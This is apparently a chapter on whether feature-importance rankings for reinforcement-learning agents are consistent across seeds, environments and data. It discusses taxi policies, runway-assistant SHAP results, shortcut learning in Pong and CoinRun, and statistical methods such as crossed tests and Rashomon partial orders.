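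Randomness makes it hard to confirm that two policies behave identically just by watching them. If they differ only in a situation that arises once in 1,000 episodes, there is a 90% chance that 100 test episodes will miss it. Gross and colleagues therefore compared the policies' induced Markov chains. An induced Markov chain lists every state the policy can reach and the probability of each next state:

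$$P^\pi(s'\mid s) = P(s'\mid s,\pi(s)).$$

If two policies have the same chain, no amount of watching the taxi's movements can tell them apart. The experiment had four steps:

1. A model checker, a program that analyses every possible course of events, computed a policy certain to finish five jobs. The researchers recorded its action in every state of the task.
2. They trained 100 neural networks to copy these actions, using the same data but a different seed for each network.
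3. They built each network's induced Markov chain and grouped the networks whose chains were identical.
4. Within the largest group, they ranked the features by gradient, averaging over all the states in the training data.

The networks fell into ten groups. The largest contained 82 networks, all certain to finish five jobs, and all the networks in the other groups sometimes or always failed. Many of the 82 had different rankings. The paper lists 21 of them, which share nine different rankings. Three of the nine are shown here:

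| Feature | Networks 4 and 54 | Networks 14 and 47 | Networks 7 and 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode finished | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fuel | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Taxi's x position | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Taxi's y position | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Passenger on board | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Jobs done | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Destination's x position | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Destination's y position | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Passenger's x position | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Passenger's y position | 8 | 6 | 6 |

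Gradients over a fixed set of states involve no random sampling, so estimation noise can't explain the differences. But the differences are small. The same four features lead all nine rankings. The average Spearman correlation between rankings is 0.94, and the lowest, between the first two columns of the table, is 0.85. Gross and colleagues count any change of order as a difference, even a swap between ninth and tenth place. The true disagreement may be larger, because the paper lists only rankings that at least two networks share, and the unlisted networks could have more unusual ones.

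The top-ranked feature, the flag for a finished episode, is an odd result because it presumably never changes while the taxi still has decisions to make. A gradient can be large even for a feature that never changes, so this ranking doesn't show which features guide the taxi in practice.

The choice of states also weakens the conclusion that all the differences are internal. The researchers checked that the policies behave identically in the states they can reach, but computed the rankings over every state in the task. In one comparison, the full model had 72,064 states, while a policy allowed to take any action chosen by any of five networks could reach only 6,209. Two networks may choose different actions in the remaining states, which could explain some of the difference between their rankings. Ranking the features again over only the reachable states would show whether it does.

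Gross and colleagues then tested five of the identically behaving networks on more than the five jobs they had been trained to complete. The table gives the probability of completing all the jobs.

| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 |
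| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

With seven jobs, networks that had been indistinguishable ranged from always succeeding to never succeeding. A majority vote did better than the average network, but no better than network 2. The researchers also report 100% success at every length for the policy that allows any action chosen by any of the five networks. That figure is a best case. The allowed actions always included a successful one, but the policy would still need a way to pick it.

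The results show that networks that behave identically on one task can differ in ways that matter on another, but not that the rankings identify those differences. The networks had never seen a job count higher than those in the five-job task, so each had to extrapolate, yet the number of jobs done ranked only sixth to eighth in the nine listed rankings. Networks 4 and 5 have almost identical rankings, with only the taxi's two coordinates swapped, but their chances of finishing seven jobs were 0.176 and 0.94, if the network numbers mean the same in both sets of results. Testing networks with exactly the same ranking, such as 5, 15 and 50, would have been a useful control. If their chances differ just as much, the ranking is little help in predicting how a network will cope with the longer task.

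The most important limit is that none of these networks learned from reward. They copied an expert's answers for every state, which kept the training data identical and pushed them all towards the same behaviour. Agents that learn by trial and error gather their own data and, judging from the cheetahs, often seem to end up behaving quite differently. To get closer to reinforcement learning, Gross and colleagues suggest offline reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards in a fixed set of recorded experience. They also suggest removing parts of a reward-trained network in several ways that leave its behaviour unchanged. Until someone runs such an experiment, it remains unknown how often reward-trained agents with different rankings behave identically.

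## How rankings change with the environment and the data

A single fixed policy can give opposite rankings in two environments, as the lander's policy did in calm air and in wind. This differs from the taxi example, where the networks that behaved identically for five jobs and differently for seven were different policies all along.

### One policy, two rankings

Suppose a policy's output is $2x_1 + x_2$. With marginal filling-in and background data from the same environment, each feature's importance is its weight multiplied by its mean absolute deviation, which is its average distance from its mean. In an environment where both deviations are 1, the importances are 2 and 1, so $x_1$ ranks first. In another environment, where $x_1$'s deviation is 0.3 and $x_2$'s is still 1, the importances are 0.6 and 1, so $x_2$ ranks first.

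Both rankings are correct. To measure how the policy responds to each feature regardless of the environment, one can divide each importance by the feature's deviation. This recovers the weight of $x_1$ in both cases, since $2/1 = 0.6/0.3 = 2$. For a neural network, the result is only a rough average, because the response differs from state to state. The result also depends on the feature's units, since measuring $x_1$ in centimetres instead of metres would divide its weight by 100 but leave its importance unchanged.

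With conditional filling-in, the importances also depend on the correlation between the features. If the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, their importances are 1.60 and 0.80. If their correlation is 0.9 in a new environment, Rozenfeld's formula for linear models gives 1.35 and 1.20. The importances are now much closer, even though the policy and the variance of each feature are the same.

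### The swap test

A comparison between two environments can involve three changes at once: the policy (if someone retrained the agent), the background data and the states explained. Swapping them one at a time shows which changed the ranking. This requires only logged states from both environments and a copy of each policy.

Suppose feature $x_1$ has a mean of zero in environments A and B, with a standard deviation of 1 in A and 0.3 in B, while feature $x_2$ has the same distribution in both environments. The original policy is $2x_1 + x_2$, and an agent retrained in B learns $4x_1 + x_2$.

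| Policy | Background data | Explained states | Importance of $x_1$ | Importance of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | A | 2 | 1 |
| Retrained | A | A | 4 | 1 |
| Original | B | A | 2 | 1 |
| Original | A | B | 0.6 | 1 |
| Retrained | B | B | 1.2 | 1 |

Swapping the explained states reverses the order, but swapping the background data has no effect because a linear policy's scores depend on the background data only through its averages, which are the same. The retrained agent responds twice as strongly to $x_1$, but the smaller variation in B hides most of this change. The first and last rows therefore show the same order, and someone who compared only those two might conclude that nothing had changed.

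Swapping one component at a time can also miss a cause of a ranking change. Suppose $x_1$ is equally often −1 and 1 in environment A, and equally often 1.7 and 2.3 in environment B, so its average shifts from 0 to 2. With the original policy, swapping either the background data or the explained states alone gives importances of 4 for $x_1$ and 1 for the other feature, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Swapping both gives 0.6 and 1, which reverses it. It's therefore safer to compute all eight combinations of policy, background and states, and to rerun each one to find its noise floor.

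The mixed combinations need some care because an agent from environment A may never have seen states like those in B, so its response to them may be close to arbitrary. Combining B's states with A's background can also produce inputs that occur in neither environment. A swap therefore shows what the calculation depends on, but sometimes with inputs the agent wouldn't encounter. A learned explainer is a fourth item to swap, because it can also be out of date, as *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* showed in its experiments with old data.

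### Three airports

Air traffic controllers choose the runway configuration, which is the set of runways used for arrivals and departures. *Runway Configuration Assistance*, by Memarzadeh and Kalyanam, describes a NASA tool that uses offline reinforcement learning on historical records to recommend one.

In *Enhancing Runway Configuration Assistant Model*, Ebensperger, Razzaghi and colleagues ranked the tool's features using data from Charlotte, Dallas/Fort Worth and Denver. The features include wind, cloud ceiling, visibility, the numbers of arrivals and departures, and the hour of day. They computed SHAP values for a test set of 300 states and compared them with permutation importance, the loss of accuracy when they shuffled a feature. The table also gives the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that reflects both wrong and missed choices.

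| Airport | Accuracy | F1 score | Most important by SHAP | Most important by permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotte | 81.8% | 0.814 | Wind, then cloud ceiling | Wind |
| Dallas/Fort Worth | 80.2% | 0.777 | Wind, then cloud ceiling | Wind |
| Denver | 53.0% | 0.512 | Wind | Hour of the day |

Visibility ranked third by SHAP at Charlotte and Dallas/Fort Worth. The hour of day had a significant effect only at Denver, which Ebensperger and colleagues attributed to controllers' preferences and operating constraints there.

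That may be right, but the comparison can't separate the possible causes. The paper doesn't make clear whether each airport had its own agent. It describes running "the model" on each airport's data and suggests that Denver may need a customised one, which sounds like a single shared agent. But the airports have different runways, so it's hard to see how one set of actions could fit all three. If they did share an agent, the differences between rankings come from the states and the background data, but if each had its own, the policies may differ too.

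The states differed. The northward wind feature covered a range of 1.52 at Denver and 0.99 at Charlotte, so it would tend to get a higher importance score at Denver even if the policy responded to wind in the same way at both. The output may also have differed, because SHAP explains the score of one configuration, and Ebensperger and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear which configuration was explained in one of their single-decision plots.

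The Denver agent was also wrong almost half the time, so its ranking is a weak guide to what controllers do. The permutation result is better evidence. Shuffling the hour made the agent less accurate, so the hour must contain some information about the right choice. The hour could be a proxy for something that follows a daily pattern, such as a change in traffic that the other features don't capture.

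Ebensperger and colleagues treat the similarity between SHAP and permutation importance as evidence that the SHAP results are accurate. But at Denver, the airport they single out, the two methods rank different features first. The way the researchers grouped the features could be part of the reason.

### Averaging or summing within a group

The tool represents the hour as 24 separate flags, one of which is on at any time. Ebensperger and colleagues combined these into four blocks of six hours, combined the two wind components into one group, and gave each group the average of its members' SHAP values. Shapley values are shares of a total, so the natural way to combine them is to add them up:

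$$\Phi_g^{\text{sum}} = \sum_{j\in g}\phi_j, \qquad \Phi_g^{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{j\in g}\phi_j .$$

The group scores still add up to the difference between the output and its background average if they are sums, but not if they are averages. Averaging also puts large groups at a disadvantage because it divides their totals by more features. The following scores are invented, but the group sizes come from the study.

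| Group | Number of features | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 2 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One six-hour block | 6 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Cloud ceiling | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The block of hours ranks second by sum and last by average. Averaging also makes the ranking depend on how the designers encoded the data. If they had used a flag for every half-hour, each block would have 12 flags and its average would halve, even if the agent made the same recommendations.

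In the runway study, which split the day into four blocks, averaging divided each block's total score by six and wind's by two. If a block's average at Denver was more than a third of wind's, summing the scores instead would have ranked that block above wind, consistent with the permutation result. Splitting the day also lowers the hour's rank, because no single block gets credit for the whole day.

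Neither sums nor averages suit every purpose. If the eastward wind scores 0.10 and the northward wind −0.10, both methods give the wind a score of zero. That score correctly describes the wind's net effect on the recommendation, but it doesn't show whether the agent uses the wind sensors at all.

A cleaner solution is to treat each group as one player in the Shapley calculation and always hide or reveal its features together. This would also avoid some impossible inputs. When KernelSHAP hides the hour flags separately, it can keep the 3 p.m. flag from the state it is explaining and take the 9 a.m. flag from a background state, so the agent receives an input with both flags on.

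### Shortcuts in plain sight

The environment matters most when an agent relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts reward in training but not elsewhere. An importance ranking sometimes exposes a shortcut before the agent fails, mainly when the agent relies on something that obviously shouldn't matter or ignores something that obviously should.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes an agent that played an Atari pinball game. Maps of the pixels that influenced its decisions helped to show that it kept the ball in play by nudging the table and ignored the paddles. The agent still scored well, so this strategy was not apparent from its score. It would presumably have failed on a table that penalised nudging.

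Pong is a harder case because the shortcut looks like a sensible thing to pay attention to. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) measured the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball over 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 99.6%. An agent can therefore play well by following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

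An earlier paper, *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), raised a similar possibility. It reports that agents in a home-made version of Pong learned better policies against an opponent that always tracked the ball than against one that tracked it only when the ball was approaching. The paper suggests that the agents were using the opponent's paddle as an extra indicator of the ball's position. This inference came from comparing training runs, not from attribution.

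Delfosse and colleagues trained one kind of agent, an ordinary neural network, on screen images and another on lists of objects and the relations between them. They converted the second kind's policy into a readable decision tree. The importance maps for the image-based agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. The tree showed that the second kind of agent compared the height of its own paddle with the opponent's and largely ignored the ball. When the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible but left it in play, both kinds of agent dropped to the level of random play.

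Reading the tree revealed the shortcut before the failure, but the importance maps didn't. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the result calls the maps' faithfulness into question. However, the maps arguably identified what mattered, as with the score display in Amidar, because the agents did depend on the opponent's paddle. The maps couldn't show how the agents used the paddle, and a viewer who sees three highlighted objects will assume that the agent uses them as a person would.

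The ranking for a shortcut like this depends heavily on the filling-in rule. Conditional filling-in would divide the credit almost equally between the ball and the opponent's paddle, whichever one the agent uses, because the position of each predicts the position of the other. Marginal filling-in can tell them apart by showing the agent screens on which the paddle is nowhere near the ball. Such screens never occur in normal play, but they do occur if the opponent behaves differently, which makes them useful for finding shortcuts.

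Rankings also depend on the environment in which they are measured. Suppose an agent's command is the height of the opponent's paddle plus 0.1 times the height of the ball, and both heights typically deviate from their averages by 40 pixels. The paddle's marginal importance is 40 and the ball's is 4. If the paddle jams near the middle of the screen and deviates by only 2 pixels, its importance falls to 2 and the ball ranks first. The new ranking looks better, although the agent now misses most shots because it still follows the paddle.

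Saliency maps also differ between Pong agents. Greydanus and colleagues examined an agent that beat the same kind of scripted opponent over 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle and did not highlight the ball. They inferred that the agent had overfitted to its predictable opponent, which they could not have learned from its behaviour alone. The map gave a useful warning, although it highlighted the agent's own paddle and not the opponent's.

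### Changing the game to find the shortcut

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, claim that changing the environment is the only way to expose such shortcuts explicitly. That may well be true for ordinary neural networks, but it isn't true in general, since the decision tree exposed a shortcut without any change to the game. The researchers built more than 224 variations of Atari games, most of them simpler than the originals. In one version of Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a road where all the cars have stopped.

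People who had practised the original games for 10 to 15 minutes did better on 13 of 15 variations, while the agents mostly did worse. Even IMPALA, one of the more robust algorithms, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15. Agents that used decision trees over lists of objects lost less than 30% of their performance on nine.

Blüml and colleagues take these drops as evidence of shortcuts, because the tasks had become easier. But a game that is easier for a person can still differ from what a network was trained on, and an agent may fail only because its training never included a stationary car. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a more specific check, scoring agents on the suspected substitute goal as well as the real one. If an agent fails at the real goal but still does well on the substitute, it has kept its skills and is pursuing the wrong goal.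 Poor scores on both may only mean that the agent can't act competently in the changed environment.

### The coin and the wall

The best-studied shortcut comes from CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and must dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only reward. In training, the coin is always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal.

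Attribution in ordinary levels gave little warning of how a CoinRun agent would behave when the coins were moved. *Understanding RL Vision* traced the agent's value estimate back to the objects on the screen and found that coins received positive scores, as one would expect if the agent were pursuing them. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) then ran the same published agent in levels with moved coins, and the agent ignored them unless it happened to run into one.

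Part of the explanation is that the scores were for the value estimate, which the policy doesn't have to follow. Langosco and colleagues showed this in their own agent by giving it an end wall it could walk through. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent continued through the wall all 114 times it got there. A ranking based on the value estimate would have been a poor guide to where this agent was going.

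The value estimate didn't depend much on the coin either. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, it was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Gradient maps of the value estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. These maps might have made someone suspicious, but the researchers produced them after seeing the agent fail.

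When jbkjr and Langosco repeated the attribution in levels where the coin had been moved, the coin generally no longer received positive scores. Jacob Hilton, who worked on *Understanding RL Vision*, pointed out in a reply that they had used the new levels both to supply the states to explain and to select which of the network's internal features the method displayed. The coin might still have affected the value estimate, but too weakly for its feature to be selected. Hilton suggested selecting the features from ordinary levels and using them to explain states from the new levels, which amounts to a swap test.

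The evidence from mazes is similar. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with cheese in the top right corner, then moved the cheese and found that the agent still tended to head for that corner. Trim and Grayston (2024) later used saliency maps to visualise the same tendency. The maps may help to explain such a bias, but a behavioural test had already revealed it.

### Varied training environments

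More varied training can make an agent both more reliable and easier to interpret. *Understanding RL Vision* tested this by training CoinRun agents on between 100 and 100,000 different levels, with two agents for each number of levels. Two researchers then judged what share of each network's features consistently picked out the same objects and had sensible attributions. The table shows averages over both agents and both researchers.

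| Training levels | Success on new levels | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the agents completed over 99% of their training levels, so their training performance didn't reveal the difference, but the attributions did. For the agent trained on 100 levels, attributions were highest on irrelevant background objects, and the agent seemed to have memorised how long each level took. Attribution can expose this shortcut too, because nobody would expect the scenery to matter.

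The judgements were rough. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher considered 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. They describe the link between variety and interpretability as still highly unproven.

Training on many levels doesn't help if they all share the same shortcut. CoinRun's layouts vary endlessly, but the coin is always at the end, so ordinary training never forces an agent to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *coinrun videos*, a page of recordings, shows an agent that trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level and learned to collect it wherever it was. The maze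 agent needed more variety. It kept using location as a substitute for the cheese until the cheese could appear in quite a large region around the corner.

Similar changes have worked elsewhere. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) reports that varying the opponent's behaviour in Pong produced more general skills. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from their object-based agent's input, and the retrained agent could play both the normal game and the version with an invisible opponent. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that had to reach a goal while avoiding lava, with both always in the same places. Its policy was a readable decision tree, so the researchers could see that it hadn't learned to look for the goal. As they expected, the agent got stuck when they moved the goal or the lava. Retraining it with random positions fixed the problem.

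*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict such failures from how an agent was trained rather than from attribution. It uses more than 100 training procedures and tests each resulting agent in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

None of these experiments measured whether varied training also makes importance rankings steadier. There is some reason to expect steadier rankings across seeds. When two inputs always agree, as the lander's two tilt sensors do, the random starting weights can determine which one a policy relies on. If the sensors sometimes disagree in training and only the first predicts reward, every successful agent has to learn to use the first. The benefit across environments is less certain. An agent with the policy $2x_1 + x_2$ would still have a different feature ranking in environments where $x_1$ varied less, no matter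 how varied its training was.

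## What inconsistent rankings indicate about the agent or the features

Two importance rankings can disagree because of sampling noise, near-ties, redundant features, unfinished training, different strategies or different states. Some of these causes are real differences between agents, and others come from the calculation or the data. The cause is worth identifying before anyone retrains an agent or removes a feature, and one experiment can distinguish most of these causes.

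### A crossed test

A crossed test covers every combination of several conditions, here the training seed, the checkpoint, the environment and the repeat of the calculation. The rule for filling in hidden features, the reference states and the output to explain stay fixed. The output is one of the three targets in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (behaviour, outcomes or predictions).

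1. Train several agents with the same settings and different seeds.
2. Save several checkpoints of each agent after its return has levelled off.
3. In each environment, log states from all the agents and pool them. Divide the pool into states to explain and background data, and use the same division for every agent.
4. Compute the importance scores for every checkpoint with each environment's states. Repeat each calculation with new random draws.

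In this design, the environment is where the states come from, not where the agents trained. The environment's effect therefore measures how much the rankings depend on the states when the policy is fixed, and the seed's effect measures how much they depend on the policy when the states are fixed.

The order of two features depends only on the sign of the difference between their importance scores, so that difference is the simplest thing to analyse. The values below are invented and show tilt's importance score minus horizontal velocity's, in hundredths. Tilt ranks higher where the value is positive.

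| Agent (invented data) | Calm air, two repeats | Wind, two repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 1, checkpoint A | 13, 9 | 7, 3 |
| Seed 1, checkpoint B | 11, 7 | 5, 1 |
| Seed 2, checkpoint A | 1, −3 | −5, −9 |
| Seed 2, checkpoint B | −1, −5 | −7, −11 |

Each value is the overall average plus a shift from each source:

$$d_{scer} = \mu + \alpha_s + \beta_{sc} + \gamma_e + \varepsilon_{scer},$$

where $s$ is the seed, $c$ the checkpoint, $e$ the environment and $r$ the repeat. The overall average is 1. The averages for the two seeds are 7 and −5, so the seed shifts the difference by 6 in either direction. The averages for calm air and wind are 4 and −2, a shift of 3. The other shifts follow in the same way, and their squares add up to the total variance of 50.

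| Source | Shift | Squared | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 6 | 36 | 72% |
| Environment | 3 | 9 | 18% |
| Repeat | 2 | 4 | 8% |
| Checkpoint | 1 | 1 | 2% |

The checkpoint's 2% is no more than noise would produce. Two repeats of the same calculation differ by 4, which gives a single estimate a variance of 8. Each checkpoint's average covers four estimates, so noise alone would give that average a variance of 2. The checkpoint averages for seed 1 are 8 and 6, which also have a variance of 2.

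A factor's share of the variance can differ from its share of the reversals. Wind lowers the difference by 6 for every checkpoint but never reverses the order of the averages, while changing the seed does. Real data would usually also contain interactions, such as wind reversing the order for one seed but not another. These appear as variation that the factors' separate shifts can't account for.

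A real test needs more than two seeds, because a variance estimated from two values is extremely uncertain. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) is a good example of how to report the result. It grades automatic descriptions of a language model's internal features, splits the variance of the scores by source, and gives an interval for each share. In one language model, the choice of text corpus accounted for 38% of the variance in one kind of score (95% interval 29% to 48%) and 60% in another kind (47% to 72%). The split depends on what is being measured, so a split for one pair of features may not hold for another pair.

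Studies of ordinary prediction models disagree about which source of inconsistency is largest. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports that, for models of students in four online courses, changing the model's training seed changed the importance scores a lot, while changing the explainer's seed changed them much less. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found that the largest source depends on the dataset. Retraining the model generally caused more disagreement than rerunning SHAP on two datasets with fewer than 1,000 examples, but rerunning SHAP caused more on two with about 45,000. They varied one seed at a time, so they couldn't detect interactions between the seeds.

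### From pattern to cause

| Pattern | Likely cause | Test to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats on one agent disagree | Estimation error | Use more coalitions and background states; the disagreement should shrink |
| Only the low ranks swap | Differences too small to order | Compare the gaps between scores with their error |
| Two features trade places but their joint score holds | Redundancy | Give the two features conflicting values and see which one the action follows |
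| Rankings settle as the return levels off | Unfinished training | Train for longer and compare the later checkpoints |
| Agents with different seeds act differently in the same states | Several strategies | Group the agents by behaviour and compare rankings within each group |
| A fixed set of states restores agreement | Changed data, not a changed policy | Run the swap test and compare the agents' actions |
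| Hiding any one feature makes the agent collapse | A ranking is the wrong summary | Measure failures for each feature, then retrain without it |

Repeated runs come first because noise alone can produce most of the other patterns. Near-ties are usually harmless at the bottom of a ranking, but they can also occur at the top. Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP on one neural network trained on credit data. The top feature for a given prediction differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs, although the scores changed very little. It's often more sensible to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and treat anything smaller as a tie, than to keep sampling until a near-tie separates.

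If two features are redundant, agents may divide the same reliance differently between them. One score then rises as the other falls, and their joint score varies much less than either. For the landers with two identical tilt sensors, the two weights differed between seeds but always added up to 1. The joint score should come from adding the signed scores in each state before taking the absolute value. For the policy $3x_1-2x_2$, the separate importances are in the ratio 3:2 and would add up to 5, but the joint importance is only 1. It's also best not to rescale each ranking so that its scores total 100%, because a rise in one score then forces at least one other to fall, even when the features are unrelated.

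Rankings can also differ between seeds because training has barely changed the network. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) reports this for networks trained on coral data, where the gradient-based ranking mainly reflected the random starting weights. One could check an agent for this by also ranking the features using its untrained network. If the agent's ranking after training is closer to its untrained ranking than to those of other trained agents, it probably still reflects the starting weights.

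When agents have learned several strategies, averaging their scores can produce a ranking that fits none of them. Suppose half of the agents walk and half hop, with these invented scores:

| Agents | Hip angle | Torso angle | Knee angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Hopping | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The average ranks torso angle first, but no agent does.

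Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, found a real case of this in models that classify tissue from gene activity. Bensmail reconstructed a published method, refitted it to 20 resamples of the patients, and averaged the explanations to get a list of the top 50 genes. The most similar model had only 23 of those genes in its top 50, and no gene on the list was in the top 50 of all 20 models.

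Bensmail also tested whether the disagreement came from the data. Using the same patients to explain every model didn't restore agreement, so the models themselves differed. For agents, using a fixed set of states may well restore agreement, as it would for the same lander flown in calm air and in wind. Agreement still doesn't prove that two policies are the same, since $2x_1+x_2$ and $4x_1+x_2$ can give the same feature ranking, so one should also compare the policies' actions.

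In the Hopper task, hiding any feature ruined the agent's return, so an engineer could learn almost nothing from the ranking about which sensor the robot could lose. A more useful summary would give the chance that the robot falls within, for example, 100 steps of losing each sensor.

### Grouping and retraining

Grouping correlated features lets rankings that disagree about two sensors agree about the quantity both measure, such as tilt. However, the grouped ranking no longer shows which sensor the agent uses, which matters if one of them breaks. The groups also need to be based on the correlations or the physical design, not on the rankings, because repeatedly merging features that swap places will eventually produce a stable ranking for any agent, at the latest when all the features are in one group. A correlation measured in calm air may also not hold in wind.

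Some researchers remove correlated features instead. Before modelling house prices in *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) kept only one feature from each pair with a rank correlation above 0.55, because they expected competing models to rely on different members of the pair. Removing features gives steadier explanations, but an agent that trained without its second tilt sensor can't use it if the first one fails.

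Retraining without a feature takes a lot of computation, and it shows how much the task requires the feature, not how much the original agent relies on it. It can also hide the importance of features that overlap. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues, 2023) points out that performance doesn't change when a correlated feature can replace the missing one. If a lander had two identical tilt sensors, each would look dispensable, but the lander might crash if it had neither.

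### Intervals over good models

A single ranking hides how much a feature's importance varies among equally good models. Donnelly and colleagues estimate the whole distribution:

1. Draw $B$ new datasets from the original by sampling its examples with replacement.
2. For each new dataset $b$, find the Rashomon set $\mathcal{R}_b$ of good models.
3. Compute the importance $\phi_j$ of feature $j$ in each of these models.
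4. Average the share of models in which the importance is at most $k$:

$$\widehat{\text{RID}}_j(k) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|\{f\in\mathcal{R}_b : \phi_j(f)\le k\}|}{|\mathcal{R}_b|}.$$

Each dataset counts equally, no matter how many models fit it. If a feature has no importance in 5 of the 10 models for one dataset and in 10 of the 100 models for another, the estimated probability that it has no importance is $(0.5+0.1)/2 = 0.3$.

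The resampling matters because the set of good models can change a great deal with the data. Donnelly and colleagues drew 500 resamples of one small artificial dataset, and the number of good decision trees ranged from ten to over ten thousand. One feature's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample, which suggests that some good trees don't need it, but from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, which suggests that they all do. Intervals from the full method did better, containing the true importance 95% of the time in simulations where it was known.

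This method is hard to use with agents for two reasons. Donnelly and colleagues could find the complete set of good models only for decision trees, linear models and generalised linear models, not for neural networks. The method also needs 738 resampled datasets to get within 0.05 of the right probability with 95% confidence, and few people could train agents on that many.

A practical substitute is to train several agents and report the range of each feature's score, though this range understates how much the score can vary. If the scores from different seeds are independent draws from one distribution, the next agent's score falls outside the range of the first $n$ with probability $2/(n+1)$. That probability is 18% for ten agents and 5% for 39.

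Separate intervals for each feature also don't show how the features rank within each agent. Suppose tilt and height score 0.5 and 0.4 for one agent, and 0.3 and 0.2 for another. The two features' ranges overlap, but tilt ranks higher for both agents.

### Keeping only what good models agree on

Laberge and colleagues rank one feature above another only if that order holds in every good model, so the resulting partial order may leave some pairs of features unordered. They illustrate this with five networks trained on an artificial task in which features $x_1$ and $x_2$ mattered equally. For one prediction, $x_2$ scored higher than $x_1$ in four networks and lower in the other. Averaging the scores put $x_2$ first, although the network that favored $x_1$ had the second-lowest error of the five. The partial order places both features above $x_3$ and leaves them unordered relative to each other.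 It omits $x_4$, which had no real effect, because the sign of its score differed between networks.

Laberge and colleagues accept a relation only if all the models support it, not just 90% of them. They argue that if a model is good enough to include, its disagreement is enough to cast doubt on the claim. Their other reason is that majorities can produce circular orders, while unanimous relations can't. Suppose three agents rank their features A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so no ranking fits all three majorities.

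The taxi networks trained by Gross and colleagues show how this would work for agents. The 21 networks they list have nine different rankings of ten features, and all nine rankings agree on the order of 37 of the 45 pairs. The flag for a finished episode always comes first. Fuel and the taxi's two coordinates come next, in no agreed order, and the flag for a passenger on board is always fifth. Among the other five features, the number of jobs done always ranks above both x coordinates (the passenger's and the destination's), and three further relations hold. These shared relations describe the group much better than nine separate rankings do. However, the list leaves out the other 61 networks that behave identically, and including them could remove relations but not add any.

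Unanimity among a few agents isn't very strong evidence. If $m$ rankings are unrelated, they all put a given pair of features in the same order with probability $2^{1-m}$. Eight features form 28 pairs, so three unrelated rankings would agree by chance on an average of seven pairs, and six rankings would agree on about one.

The partial order also depends on which models count as good. A looser standard admits more models and leaves fewer relations in the order. When Laberge and colleagues allowed an error rate about three percentage points above the best in an experiment on predicting income, just over half of the possible statements about signs and order remained. They have exact methods for linear and additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests, but not for neural networks. For those, they suggest training a few networks to be as different from each other as possible. If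 some agents walk and others hop, it would probably be better to make a partial order for each strategy, since a single order might contain hardly any relations.

### Inconsistency doesn't prove that a policy is unreliable

Hwang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that confidently rejects a loan application. Two runs of SHAP on the same model and application produced top-three lists with no features in common. The model hadn't changed between the runs, so it can't have become less reliable. They also found more generally that confident predictions can have unstable rankings, so an unstable ranking isn't a good sign that a model is unsure.

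When separately trained agents have different feature rankings, that doesn't show that any of them is worse at its task either. All 82 of the taxi networks in the largest group were certain to finish their five jobs, whatever their rankings. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) likewise finds different attributions among models that make the same predictions.

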